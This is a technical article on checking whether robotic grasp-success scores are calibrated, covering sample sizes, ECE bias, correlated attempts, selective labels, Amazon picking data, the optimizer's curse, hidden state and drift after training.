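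A team should also fix the number of attempts in advance, because stopping as soon as the figures look good tends to produce figures that are good partly by luck. Some statistical tests permit early stopping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes one that compares two policies using up to 32% fewer trials than alternatives of equal power. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), points out that a team that stops early this way has to report a different kind of interval, called a confidence sequence.

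Finally, the team groups the attempts by score and compares each group's average score with its success rate. Suppose 138 attempts have scores between 0.85 and 0.95, with an average of 0.90, and 110 of them succeed. The success rate is 79.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 72% to 86%, so the scorer is overconfident in this range by 4 to 18 percentage points. Unlike the textbook plus-or-minus formula, the Wilson method never gives limits below 0% or above 100%.

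### The cost in attempts

For a success rate *p* and a 95% interval of plus or minus *d*, the number of independent attempts needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

| True success rate | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,146 |
| 90% | 138 | 864 | 3,457 |

The 138 attempts needed to measure a 90% success rate must all have scores in the range under test. If only one grasp in ten gets such a score, the robot has to make about 1,380 attempts to collect them. Measuring the success rate to within 5 points in each of ten ranges covering the whole scale takes about 2,570 attempts, even if the team can choose how many fall in each range. At one attempt a minute, that is 43 hours of robot time.

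Published physical tests are often far smaller. In *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation*, the proposed method succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the baseline in 3 of 10. That is reasonable evidence that the proposed method is better, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 55% to 99.7%, so confidence scores of 0.6 and 0.99 would both be compatible with the result.

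The Toyota Research Institute runs 50 physical rollouts for each task, policy and condition, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, in random order and without telling the operators which policy is running. The institute's team warned that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". *Physical AI* calculates that telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking a single scorer that reports 0.7 when the true rate is 0.6 takes fewer trials, about 172 by the same calculation, because the reported score is known and only the success rate has to be estimated.

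### Why a perfect scorer has a positive ECE

With few attempts, ECE is misleading in one direction. Take 50 attempts in ten groups of five, where every grasp has an even chance and the scorer correctly reports 0.5. Five attempts can't produce two and a half successes. The nearest results are two or three, which already put the group 10 points off. The gap is 0.1 with probability 20/32, 0.3 with probability 10/32 and 0.5 with probability 2/32, so the expected ECE is

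(20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5) / 32 = 0.1875

or about 0.19, for a scorer with no calibration error at all. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) gives the general reason. ECE adds up absolute gaps, which are never negative, so a group that does well by chance can't cancel one that does badly.

The table shows the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated scorer with ten equal groups.

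| Attempts | Every true chance 0.5 | Every true chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.033 |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

Huang and colleagues ran 151 physical rollouts in their VLAConf test. With that many attempts, the figure would still be about 0.10 if each attempt were equally likely to succeed or fail.

The two columns differ because outcomes vary less when success is nearly certain. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that this bias depends on the model's accuracy. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten will therefore tend to look better calibrated than one that succeeds half the time, even if both scorers are perfectly calibrated. The same thing happens when a team tests one scorer on easy objects and then on hard ones.

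Using fewer groups, or bins, reduces the noise but can hide real errors, as it did for scorer D. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives bounds on the total bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of attempts, then uses these bounds to find the number of bins that minimises the bias.

A team can also simulate how much ECE to expect from chance. For each actual score, a computer draws a random success or failure, treating the score as the true probability of success. The team then computes the ECE from these simulated outcomes and repeats the process thousands of times. In the example with 50 attempts, a perfectly calibrated scorer has an ECE of 0.26 or more about 6% of the time, so a measured value of 0.25 would be poor evidence of miscalibration.

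*V-ECE* (2026) instead uses separate data to find the errors and to measure them. In the simplest version, the team uses half of the attempts only to decide in which score ranges the scores are too high and in which they are too low. On the other half, it averages the gap between score and outcome, counting a gap as positive if it has the expected sign and negative if it doesn't. For perfectly calibrated scores, the expected result is zero, and wrong guesses about the direction can only lower the estimate. This removes the upward bias but not the noise. With 25 attempts left for measuring, each with a 50% chance of success, the estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.10.

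The best simulated result in ActiveGrasp is an ECE of 0.02 over the executed grasps. The same scorer had an ECE of 0.05 to 0.07 when the robot chose its camera views by other methods. With 359 grasps and a success rate of 88%, a perfectly calibrated scorer would have an ECE of about 0.04 if the scores filled ten groups evenly, and about 0.01 if they all fell into one. So the difference between 0.02 and 0.05 could well be chance, but the difference between 0.02 and the uncalibrated version's 0.28 is too large for that. Lei and colleagues also ran physical trials, in which their method succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts and its three rivals in 20 or 21, but they report no ECE for these trials, so their evidence for calibration comes only from simulation.

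### Repeated attempts on the same object

All of these calculations assume independent attempts, but ten attempts on one mug are not independent, because the mug's shape and surface affect all ten. Many of the grasps that Rubert and colleagues repeated gave the same result every time. Once such a grasp has succeeded, repeating it adds little information about other grasps.

If a robot makes *m* attempts on each object, and outcomes on the same object have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose a team makes ten attempts on each of ten objects, and *ρ* is 0.3. The factor is 3.7, so the 100 attempts are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. For a success rate of 90%, the 95% confidence interval widens from plus or minus 6 points to plus or minus 11. If the robot either always succeeded or always failed on each object, the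 100 attempts would be equivalent to ten. Making one attempt on each of 100 objects would avoid this problem without using more robot time, though the team would have to find 100 objects.

Whether the correlation matters depends on the claim. If a factory robot will only handle ten parts, it can be tested on those ten, and repeated attempts are the right way to learn about each one. For a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of rollouts, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*.

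A cluster bootstrap accounts for the dependence between grasp attempts on the same object. *GraspBench* compares grasping methods on 540 simulated scenarios, made up of 20 robot-object pairs in 27 arrangements each. To get an interval for the difference between two methods, the software draws 20 pairs at random with replacement, keeps all 27 outcomes of each pair together, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this 50,000 times and reports the middle 95% of the results. A calibration study can do the same for the gap between confidence score and success rate by drawing whole objects instead of single attempts.

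*Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as sources of dependence, in addition to objects. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, each job starts from whatever state the previous one left behind, so a whole run has to count as one unit unless the analysis models the dependence. It also cautions that the usual corrections for clustering can be unreliable when there are few runs. A team that has tested five objects a hundred times each therefore can't get a reliable interval through statistical corrections alone.

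### One failure among 69 grasps

In 2017, Mahler and colleagues ran the best-known early physical test of a grasp scorer. They tested Dex-Net 2.0, whose network was trained only on simulated examples, on 40 household objects, including a can opener and a washcloth. The robot succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts. The researchers called a grasp robust if its score was above 0.5. Of the 69 robust grasps, 68 succeeded, which gives the 99% in the paper's abstract.

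The exact 95% interval for 68 successes in 69 attempts runs from 92.2% to 99.96%. If the true success rate were 92.2%, a result this good or better would have a probability of only 2.5%. If it were 99.96%, a result this bad or worse would have that same probability. The data are thus compatible with failure rates from one in 13 to one in 2,000. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 100 attempts covered only 40 objects.

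The 99% is a precision, the success rate of all grasps above a threshold:

precision = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* > 0.5)

Calibration is how closely each score matches the success rate of grasps given that score, whereas precision doesn't depend on the scores once they have passed the threshold. The precision would be 99% whether all 69 grasps had scored 0.55, which is 44 points too low, or 0.99, which is within half a point of the actual success rate.

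The trials provide some evidence about calibration because the robot executed its best grasp even when the score was 0.5 or lower. The counts below follow from the published percentages for three physical trials.

| Physical trial (2017) | Successes, score above 0.5 | Successes, score 0.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 8 known 3D-printed objects | 32 of 34 (94%) | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| 10 new household objects | 29 of 29 (100%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
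| 40 new household objects | 68 of 69 (99%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

In the trial with 40 objects, grasps scored at or below 0.5 succeeded 84% of the time (exact interval 66% to 95%), so their scores were clearly too low. This alone puts the trial's ECE at 0.10 or more, provided no group mixes scores from both sides of the threshold. The network had received extra training on simulated images of the eight known objects, and for these the threshold hardly separated good grasps from bad ones. A robot that refused every grasp below 0.5 would have given up 42 successes on these objects to avoid four failures.

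Precision is also hard to interpret without the number of grasps used to calculate it. Mahler and colleagues trained one version of the network on 400 physical grasps. It scored every grasp in its trials above 0.5, so its 80% precision on the known objects is the same as its success rate. The same table lists a precision of 100% for a support vector machine (an older type of classifier), although none of its 80 grasps scored above 0.5.

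### Low scores without outcomes

If the robot in these trials had refused all grasps with scores of 0.5 or lower, the last column of the table would be empty. Its log would show 68 successes in 69 attempts, and nobody would know that 26 of the 31 rejected grasps would have worked. This is the problem of selective labels, which arises because the score helps decide which grasps get an outcome. If the robot hands a grasp to a person, the person's success doesn't supply the missing outcome, because it doesn't show whether the robot's grasp would have worked.

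The remedy is to attempt some low-scoring grasps at random, with a probability chosen in advance, and to give each of them more weight. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability that the robot attempts grasp *i*, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected success rate is

*q* = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) / Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ)

A grasp that the robot had a one-in-ten chance of attempting counts ten times, once for itself and once for each of nine similar grasps that the robot skipped. The same weights work for the Brier score, with the squared error in place of *y*ᵢ.

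Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 grasps. It attempts all 800 that score above its threshold, and 760 succeed. It attempts each of the other 200 with probability 0.1, which happens to give 20 attempts and 12 successes. The plain success rate in the log is 772 out of 820, or 94%. The weighted rate counts each of those 20 attempts ten times, giving (760 + 120) / (800 + 200), or 88%, which is the better estimate for all 1,000 grasps. Its margin of error is wider, about 4.5 points instead of 1.6, because the estimate for the 200 low-scoring grasps is based on only 20 attempts.

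If every grasp in a score range has the same attempt probability, the weights cancel and the unweighted success rate of the attempted grasps is correct. The weights matter when a range includes grasps from both sides of the threshold, when the attempt probability also depends on something besides the score, such as the type of object, or when the team wants one figure for all proposed grasps.

Weighting cannot correct for grasps that the robot never attempts, since *π*ᵢ is then zero. It also fails if the probabilities are unknown. An operator who takes over whenever a grasp looks precarious removes likely failures from the log for reasons that the log may not contain, and the remaining grasps make the robot look better than it is. Random attempts can also fail, as eight of the 20 in the example did. A team may try low-scoring grasps only on objects that survive a fall, but then it learns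 nothing about how such grasps perform on glass.

Even without a threshold, a picking robot produces selective labels, because it executes only the candidates it ranks highest. Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, note that a working Amazon robot can try only one or a few picks per scene. In their main dataset, where an existing planner chose the picks, about 92% succeeded. In a smaller set of about 13,000 picks chosen at random from the candidates, about 81% succeeded, and many of these picks were on items partly hidden under others. A test on the main dataset alone would reveal little about scores for picks the planner avoids.

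### What Amazon measured on millions of picks

Few laboratories could collect samples as large as those in this section, but a warehouse fleet can do so quickly. Amazon's Robin robots use eight suction cups to lift packages from a conveyor belt and place them on mobile robots. By 2023, the fleet was handling up to 5 million packages a day. To test their 2023 scorer, Li and colleagues compared six ways of ranking picks in an experiment with about 1.16 million picks per method.

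*Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes running all six methods side by side on shares of the fleet's work. This avoided the problems of the team's earlier before-and-after comparisons, which were prone to bias and unreliable when the differences were small. Ranking packages directly by the learned score gave a success rate of 93.73%, against 92.28% for the main hand-written rule.

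None of this measures calibration. The 2023 study reports success and failure rates for the robots and AUROC for the scorer. The best version of the scorer reached 0.758 on picks near the centre of the package and 0.848 on picks at random positions. The study contains no reliability diagram, ECE or Brier score. Its closest statement about calibration is that ensembles of the model "capture uncertainty very well", which it attributes to anecdotal studies. Wang and colleagues also report AUROC, at 0.906 for their best standard model, and no calibration measure.

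The data would have allowed a very precise test. Suppose 1% of the picks for one method, or 11,600, had scores in a narrow range and succeeded 94% of the time. If the picks were independent, the confidence interval for that success rate would be plus or minus 0.4 points. But they are unlikely to be fully independent. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of their scorer's mistakes to hardware problems it had no information about, such as worn suction cups. A worn cup affects every pick on that robot until someone replaces it, so an analyst should resample whole robots or whole days.

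A success rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, even if it comes from millions of picks. Li and colleagues report a 98% success rate in production for a method that combines the learned score with a rule about which package lies on top. The same method succeeded in 96.20% of about 90,000 picks in a validation test. (The number of successes printed for that test is 1,000 too high to match the other figures.) A closely related method succeeded in 92.78% of picks in the large experiment. The conditions differed, and perhaps the counting did too. A scorer with an average score of 0.96 would look slightly underconfident against the first rate, right against the second and overconfident by three points against the third. Sampling error is far too small to explain these differences.

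In the 2025 follow-up, which covered two million picks in test workcells, Li and colleagues used the learned score to adjust the position and rotation of each pick before execution. The paper gives the 95% interval for the older method's rate of missed picks as 2.23% to 2.23%. With a million picks, chance alone produces a margin of about plus or minus 0.03 percentage points, so the interval should be at least 2.20% to 2.26%. The drop to 1.80% is many times larger than that margin, so the improvement is not in doubt.

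The follow-up again reports failure rates but not calibration, although it relies more heavily on the predicted probabilities than the 2023 study did. In one of Li and colleagues' illustrations, the adjustments raise a pick's predicted probability of success from 0.30 to 0.90. They never check whether picks with a predicted 0.90 succeed 90% of the time, and a search for high scores also tends to find picks whose scores are too high. A first check would only need to compare each method's average predicted failure rate for executed picks with its observed rate of missed picks.

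## Why grasp scores differ from physical success rates

Suppose picks with an average score of 0.90 succeed only 80% of the time. An engineer can't identify the cause from the size of the gap alone. The network may have learned to predict something other than a successful pick, its training data may have contained too many successes, or a suction cup may have recently worn out. Several causes can also act at once and partly cancel out. To tell them apart, the engineer needs evidence that would be expected from only one of them.

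### Labels that stand in for success

Suppose a network's score *s* is exactly the chance that a grasp will meet its simulated training criterion. Let *q*₁ be the physical success rate of grasps that meet the criterion and *q*₀ the rate of grasps that don't. If the image holds no further information about the outcome, the physical chance of success is

P(*Y* = 1) = *s* *q*₁ + (1 − *s*) *q*₀

A score of 1 then corresponds to a success rate of *q*₁, and a score of 0 to *q*₀.

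In 2019, Rubert and colleagues compared simulated grasp labels with physical outcomes, without using a scorer. They executed 223 planned grasps repeatedly on a real robot and recorded the most frequent outcome for each. The labels came from a simulation that closed the hand 30 times on slightly displaced copies of the object, without gravity or a table. On the robot, 55% of the grasps labeled stable held, as did about 22% of those labeled unstable. At these rates, if a network's scores were perfectly calibrated to the simulated labels, a grasp scored 0.9 would succeed on the robot about 52% of the time. Part of the mismatch arises because the robot never placed the hand exactly where the simulation had it.

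Human judgment was no better as a label. Online workers looked at pictures of the planned grasps and called 88 of 89 stable, so the share of those that held, 60%, is just the base rate.

Changing the criterion used to label training grasps can change the scores a lot without changing the robot's success rate. In the 2017 physical trials of Dex-Net 2.0, Mahler and colleagues compared two networks of the same design on the eight 3D-printed objects. One learned from their usual measure of resistance to disturbing forces, and the other from whether a grasp had at least a 25% chance of force closure, meaning its contacts could resist a push or twist from any direction. The robot succeeded in 83% of 80 attempts with each network, but 44% of the grasps planned with the first network scored above 0.5, compared with 89% for the second.

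For the same reason, a score of 0.8 from one grasp generator does not necessarily indicate the same chance of success as 0.8 from another. *GraspBench* notes that nobody has standardised score calibration across generators.

To test whether the training label causes the difference, an engineer can compute that label for grasps the robot has executed, using the pose the gripper reached. If the scores match the share of grasps that meet the label's criterion but not the share that hold the object, the label is the cause.

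### Too many failures in the training data, or too few

Even with the right label, a score depends on how many of the training grasps succeeded. Let *x* be everything the network receives about a grasp, and *b* the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds of success:

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) / P(*Y* = 0 | *x*) = [P(*x* | *Y* = 1) / P(*x* | *Y* = 0)] × [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

The first factor on the right compares how often successes and failures look like *x*. If the robot's work has a different share of successes from the training data, but successes and failures each look the same as before, this factor doesn't change. It cancels when the odds in use are divided by the odds in training, which leaves

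odds in use = odds in training × [*b*ᵤ / (1 − *b*ᵤ)] / [*b*ₜ / (1 − *b*ₜ)]

where *b*ₜ is the base rate in training and *b*ᵤ the base rate in use. With *b*ₜ = 0.5 and *b*ᵤ = 0.8, the odds increase by a factor of 4. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

| Score learned on half-successful data | Success rate where 80% of comparable grasps succeed | Success rate where 20% succeed |
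|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 83% |

Amazon's 2023 scorer was trained on data in which 15% of picks failed, but only 6% failed in evaluation. Correcting for this difference would require multiplying its predicted odds of success by about 2.8. If the scorer had fitted its training data perfectly, a score of 0.50 would have corresponded to a 73% success rate on the evaluation picks.

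The base rate in use is comparable only if it comes from grasps sampled in the same way as the training grasps. Grasps picked by the scorer are unsuitable because good selection itself raises their success rate. In Mahler and colleagues' work on Dex-Net 2.0, randomly chosen grasps held in 58% of 80 physical attempts on the printed objects, while about 21% of the simulated training grasps had the label 1. A base-rate shift of that size would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.84. This comparison is only indicative, since the objects differed and the label was not the physical outcome. But the shift is in the same direction as the results of the trial with 40 household objects, where grasps scored at or below 0.5 succeeded far more than half the time.

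The correction also fails if the extra failures aren't typical. If a team collects them mostly from loose plastic bags, the network will learn to predict failure for bags, and a single correction factor can't undo that.

When the class balance differs between the training and test data, the points of the reliability diagram, plotted in log odds, all lie the same distance from the diagonal (ln 4, or 1.39, in the example), and AUROC is unaffected. A strict label can produce a similar pattern. To distinguish the two, an engineer can reweight the test grasps so that their base rate matches that of the training data. If the points then fall on the diagonal, the class balance was the cause.

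### Picking the highest score

A robot that executes the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose a scene has 16 candidates, each with a true success chance of 0.70, and each score is 0.70 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 16 such errors averages 1.77 standard deviations, so the highest score averages about 0.88. The robot still succeeds 70% of the time, whichever candidate it picks. The highest score is below 0.70 only if all 16 scores are, which happens in one scene out of 65,536.

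| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 70% |

The effect has been known in decision analysis as the optimizer's curse since Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, described it for choices such as which research project to fund. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let *i* be the candidate with the highest score and *j* the one with the highest true chance *p*. Then *s*ᵢ ≥ *s*ⱼ, because *i* won, and *p*ᵢ ≤ *p*ⱼ, because *j* is truly the best. It follows that

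*s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ ≥ *s*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ

The right-hand side averages zero if the scores have no bias, so the left-hand side, the winner's excess, averages zero or more.

The excess shrinks when the candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler calculated it for three options with evenly spaced values and published corrected figures in 2007. With score noise of 0.10, three grasps with true chances of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 give an average excess of 0.02, compared with 0.085 for three equal grasps, and the robot picks the best one 92% of the time. (The 2006 paper had put the excess for the spaced options at about a quarter of its correct size, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old table.)

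Choosing the highest-scoring grasp doesn't increase errors that all the candidates share. If a bad depth reading raises every score in a scene by 0.10, the chosen grasp's score is too high by that same 0.10, and selection adds nothing to it. Neighboring candidates share much of their image crop, so several hundred of them probably behave like a much smaller number of independent ones.

Unbiased scores are easy to confuse with calibrated ones. Scores are unbiased if repeated scoring of a grasp with true chance *p* would average *p*, whereas calibration concerns all the grasps that share a score:

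unbiased: E[*S* | *p*] = *p*

calibrated: E[*p* | *S* = *s*] = *s*

The 16 scores in the example are unbiased but not calibrated, because grasps that score 0.88 succeed 70% of the time, like all the others. Calibrated scores would all be 0.70. If the true chances varied around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, calibration would shrink each score's distance from 0.70 to one fifth of its original size, since 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2. The highest score would then average 0.90 before the adjustment and 0.74 after it, and 74% of the top-scoring grasps would succeed. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment.

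A scorer that is calibrated over all candidates can still be overconfident about the grasps the robot executes. Suppose half of the scenes are easy, with a true success probability of 0.9 for every candidate, and half are hard, with 0.5. In an easy scene, each candidate independently gets a score of 0.8 with probability 3/4 and 0.6 otherwise. In a hard scene, these probabilities are reversed. The scorer is perfectly calibrated over all candidates, because those scored 0.8 succeed 80% of the time and those scored 0.6 succeed 60% of the time. But with 16 candidates, nearly every scene, easy or hard, contains at least one scored 0.8. If the robot executes a candidate with the highest score, about 70% of its grasps scored 0.8 succeed.

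Selection does no harm if each score remains right after taking into account all the other scores in the scene:

P(*Yᵢ* = 1 | *S*₁, …, *Sₙ*) = *Sᵢ* for every candidate *i*

The scorer in the example fails this condition because it gives 0.8 both in a scene with twelve high scores, which is probably easy, and in a scene with four, which is probably hard. Lei and colleagues overlook the distinction when they argue that executing the grasp with the highest calibrated score guarantees the success rate. Their low calibration error partly accounts for selection, because they measured it on the grasps that the simulated robot executed. This is a good result, but a single simulated test doesn't guarantee the success rate.

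In *First Plan Then Evaluate* (2025), an evaluator trained in simulation chose among grasps for which the robot had already planned a motion. In physical tests, it predicted 90% success on average for the grasps it chose, and 80% succeeded. A conventional pipeline chose its grasps without the evaluator. The evaluator predicted 26% success on average for those grasps, and 38% of the ones executed succeeded. Choosing grasps by score favors those whose scores are too high, which could explain why the evaluator was too optimistic about its own choices. But scores that were too high at the top of the range and too low at the bottom would produce the same two gaps, and the conventional pipeline executed only about 32 grasps.

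The effect of selection can be isolated by executing the highest-scoring candidate in some scenes and a random candidate in others. If the average score matches the success rate for the random candidates but exceeds it for the winners, and the excess grows when the robot considers more candidates, selection is contributing to the gap. A further test is to compare winners with random candidates that have the same score. If their success rates differ, the scorer is like the one in the example with easy and hard scenes, which appears calibrated until the robot uses it to choose grasps.

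In the Dex-Net 2.0 trial with 40 objects, searching for high-scoring grasps should have made the scores of the executed grasps too high. But scores at or below 0.5 were much too low, so something else, perhaps the strict label or the scarcity of positive examples, must have outweighed that effect. Two large errors in opposite directions can therefore leave only a small average gap between scores and success rates.

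The curse also applies to research teams. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) points out that when an option is picked because it performed best, ordinary estimates of its performance are biased and ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable. A team that tests ten scorers and reports the best one's success rate should expect a lower rate when it tests that scorer again.

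### What the camera cannot measure

Some things that decide a grasp never reach the scorer. The object's estimated position may be off by a few millimeters, its surface may be slippery, it may be heavier than it looks, or another object may hide part of it. Let *h* stand for this hidden state. The correct score averages over its possible values:

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = Σₕ P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *h*) P(*h* | *x*)

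Scores can still be calibrated when hidden state affects whether a grasp succeeds. Suppose half of a group of identical-looking cartons are clean and half are dusty, and grasps hold 95% of the time on the clean ones and 55% on the dusty ones. The correct score for every carton is then 0.75, which a network can learn from experience with both kinds. The scores are less useful for telling good grasps from bad ones, however, because clean and dusty cartons get the same score.

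Errors arise when the score is computed from the wrong distribution of *h*, or as if nothing were hidden. Suppose a grasp holds if the jaws land within 5 mm of the planned point, and position errors have a standard deviation of 3 mm. The grasp succeeds about 90% of the time, but a planner that treats the estimated pose as exact, such as Sarowar and Kim's one-pose planner, would give it a score of 1. If the standard deviation were 5 mm, the success rate would be 68% and the score would still be 1.

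A simulation needs assumed values for properties that can't be observed. For Dex-Net 2.0, Mahler and colleagues drew friction coefficients from a normal distribution around 0.5 and gave every object a mass of 1 kg, although their robot could lift only 0.25 kg. The depth camera also sometimes missed thin parts of an object, so the space they occupied looked free. This was one of the most common causes of failed grasps.

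Naik, Iversen and colleagues calculated the sum over *h* explicitly for pose error in *Robotic Task Success Evaluation Under Multi-modal Non-Parametric Object Pose Uncertainty* (2024). Before any real attempt, they simulated each grasp with many errors in the object's pose and recorded the errors under which it succeeded. During operation, a vision system estimated the probability of each error from the camera image. The grasp's score is the total probability of the errors under which it succeeded in simulation. Two years later, Sarowar and Kim applied a similar idea in simulation with their planner, which used 16 sampled poses.

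In physical trials, Naik and colleagues tested a robot on five household objects, with 20 attempts each. In 16 of the 20, something hid about 30% or 50% of the object from the first viewpoint. They compared four ways of deciding when to grasp. Unless the method was to act on the first view, the robot moved the camera to another viewpoint whenever its confidence was too low, and gave up if it was still too low at the last one.

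| Decision rule (physical trials, 2024) | Grasps attempted | Successes | Average number of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp at once | 100 | 58 | 1 |
| Pose estimator's own confidence | 100 | 72 | 1.4 |
| Wait until pose errors look normally distributed | 91 | 75 | 3.7 |
| Predicted success above 0.6 | 97 | 91 | 2.9 |

Some of the gain over grasping immediately must come from the additional views. But the rule that waits for normally distributed errors used more views and did worse, so the success estimate probably helped too. For example, a bowl looks the same after a turn about its axis, so several poses fit the image equally well and the errors don't look normally distributed, even when the gripper could grasp the bowl in any of those poses. The robot attempted the bowl only 13 times under that rule, but 20 times when it used the success estimate, and 17 of those 20 attempts succeeded.

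Allowing for hidden state can also make scores too low. Naik and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 because predictions for the mug and the bowl rarely passed 0.7, even in clear view. They attribute this to noisy pose estimates for small, metallic objects without distinctive texture. All 20 mug grasps succeeded under the success rule, although seven were unstable. The exact 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 20 starts at 83%, so if most of those grasps had scores between 0.6 and 0.7, the scores were too low by at least 13 points. Predictions for a cracker box in clear view consistently exceeded 0.9, and 19 of 20 grasps succeeded.

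Repeating a planned grasp reveals the effect of hidden state that changes between executions, such as the finger positions behind Rubert and colleagues' mixed results. It can't reveal the effect of hidden mass or friction, which stay the same each time the robot grasps the same object. Testing for those properties requires objects that look identical but differ in mass or friction. Rubert and colleagues printed light and heavy versions of a bottle and a toaster for this purpose, though they report no firm conclusion about weight.

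A more direct test is to supply the missing information. If weighing the object or measuring its true pose closes the gap between score and success rate, hidden state was responsible. As another check, *Variational Neural Belief Parameterizations for Robust Dexterous Grasping under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) compares the failure probability implied by the planner's beliefs about the hidden state with the failure rate under deliberate perturbations, both in simulation and on hardware.

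### Changes after training

A scorer that was calibrated when tested can become miscalibrated later if new objects change the mix of inputs. This can happen when the scorer was calibrated only on average, like C with its boxes and bottles. A scorer that gave the true chance of success for every possible input would stay calibrated.

A suction cup grips less reliably as it wears, but the network's inputs stay the same. Suppose a new cup holds smooth cartons 95% of the time and a worn one 85% of the time. The network receives the same image of a carton in both cases, so it gives the same score of 0.95. Improving the network's fit can't correct this, because the image contains no information about the cup.

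Moving the camera shifts where the gripper lands. In the earlier example, with a tolerance of 5 mm and random errors of 3 mm, the grasp succeeds 90% of the time. If someone knocks the camera mount and every grasp lands another 5 mm to one side, the success rate drops to 50%, even though the images may look almost the same.

There is little physical evidence on how new objects affect calibration. The version of Dex-Net 2.0 trained on 400 physical grasps in 2017 scored every planned grasp above 0.5, yet its success rate fell from 80% on the printed objects to 68% on ten new household objects. The household objects may just have been harder, since a simple untrained rule that favored grasps near the object's center also fell, from 70% to 60%, on the same two sets. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the scores failed to reflect how unfamiliar the objects were. The intervals are also wide,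 with 80 and 50 attempts on the two sets.

A planner that searches for high-scoring grasps can generate inputs unlike its network's training data. Mahler and colleagues noticed that their network gave nonzero scores to several grasps that would miss the object completely, and suspected this was because the training data contained no such grasps. A wider search will find more of these inputs, and the planner will execute one if its score is high enough.

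When a gap appears and which robots it affects help to identify a change after training. A gap due to the training label or class balance is present from the first day and affects every robot that uses the same scorer. A gap due to a worn suction cup begins later, affects one robot and disappears when someone replaces the cup. A displaced camera makes grasps miss in a consistent direction on every kind of object, and operators can measure the offset with a calibration board without attempting any grasps. A gap due to new objects appears on any robot that handles them.

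### The network's own fit

The remaining cause, overfitting, would show up even if the test data had the same source, labels and base rate as the training data. A large network can memorise which training grasps succeeded, then keep reducing its cross-entropy loss by pushing their scores towards 0 and 1. Raising the score of a memorised success from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010, but 0.99 may be far too high for a new grasp that only resembles the memorised one.

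*Improved GQ-CNN* tested for this problem in 2018. Engineers at NoMagic.AI and the University of Warsaw built a larger network for the Dex-Net 2.0 data and trained it with and without data augmentation. The full augmentation flipped images at random, multiplied all the distances in an image by a factor close to 1, and sometimes added smooth noise. When it scaled the distances, it also scaled the gripper's depth so that the label still fit.

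The scores were very poorly calibrated without augmentation but matched the label frequencies well with it, though the paper gives no expected calibration error (ECE) or other numerical measure of the improvement. Both calibration curves use simulated labels and the easiest of the paper's three data splits, in which the same objects appear in training and validation.

| Simulated validation accuracy (2018) | Same objects and poses | New poses | New objects |
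|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 96.7% | 88.2% | 86.7% |
| With augmentation | 95.8% | 89.7% | 88.0% |

Augmentation slightly lowered accuracy on familiar objects but improved calibration on them, and it raised accuracy on new poses and new objects. This would be expected if the unaugmented network had memorised its training images. The 2018 team left robot tests to future work. Later grasping research has measured calibration, but the ECE figures that Lei and colleagues reported in 2025 also come from simulation.

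A check on held-out training data isolates poor model fit better than any robot trial. The engineer sets aside random examples before training, keeps their labels and base rate unchanged, and checks the scores of all of them, not just the highest-scoring ones. If the scores don't match the label frequencies, the model is poorly fit. If they match but still differ from success rates on the robot, the difference has another cause.

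### Does poor calibration lead to poor grasps?

The claim in *Improved GQ-CNN* that poor calibration results in a bad grasp plan doesn't hold for a search that uses only the order of the scores, such as the one Mahler and colleagues published in 2017. That search starts with 100 random candidates. In each of three rounds, it keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the candidates, fits a probability distribution to those candidates and draws 50 new ones from it. It then returns the highest-scoring candidate. Given the same random draws, a strictly increasing distortion of the scores would leave the plan unchanged.

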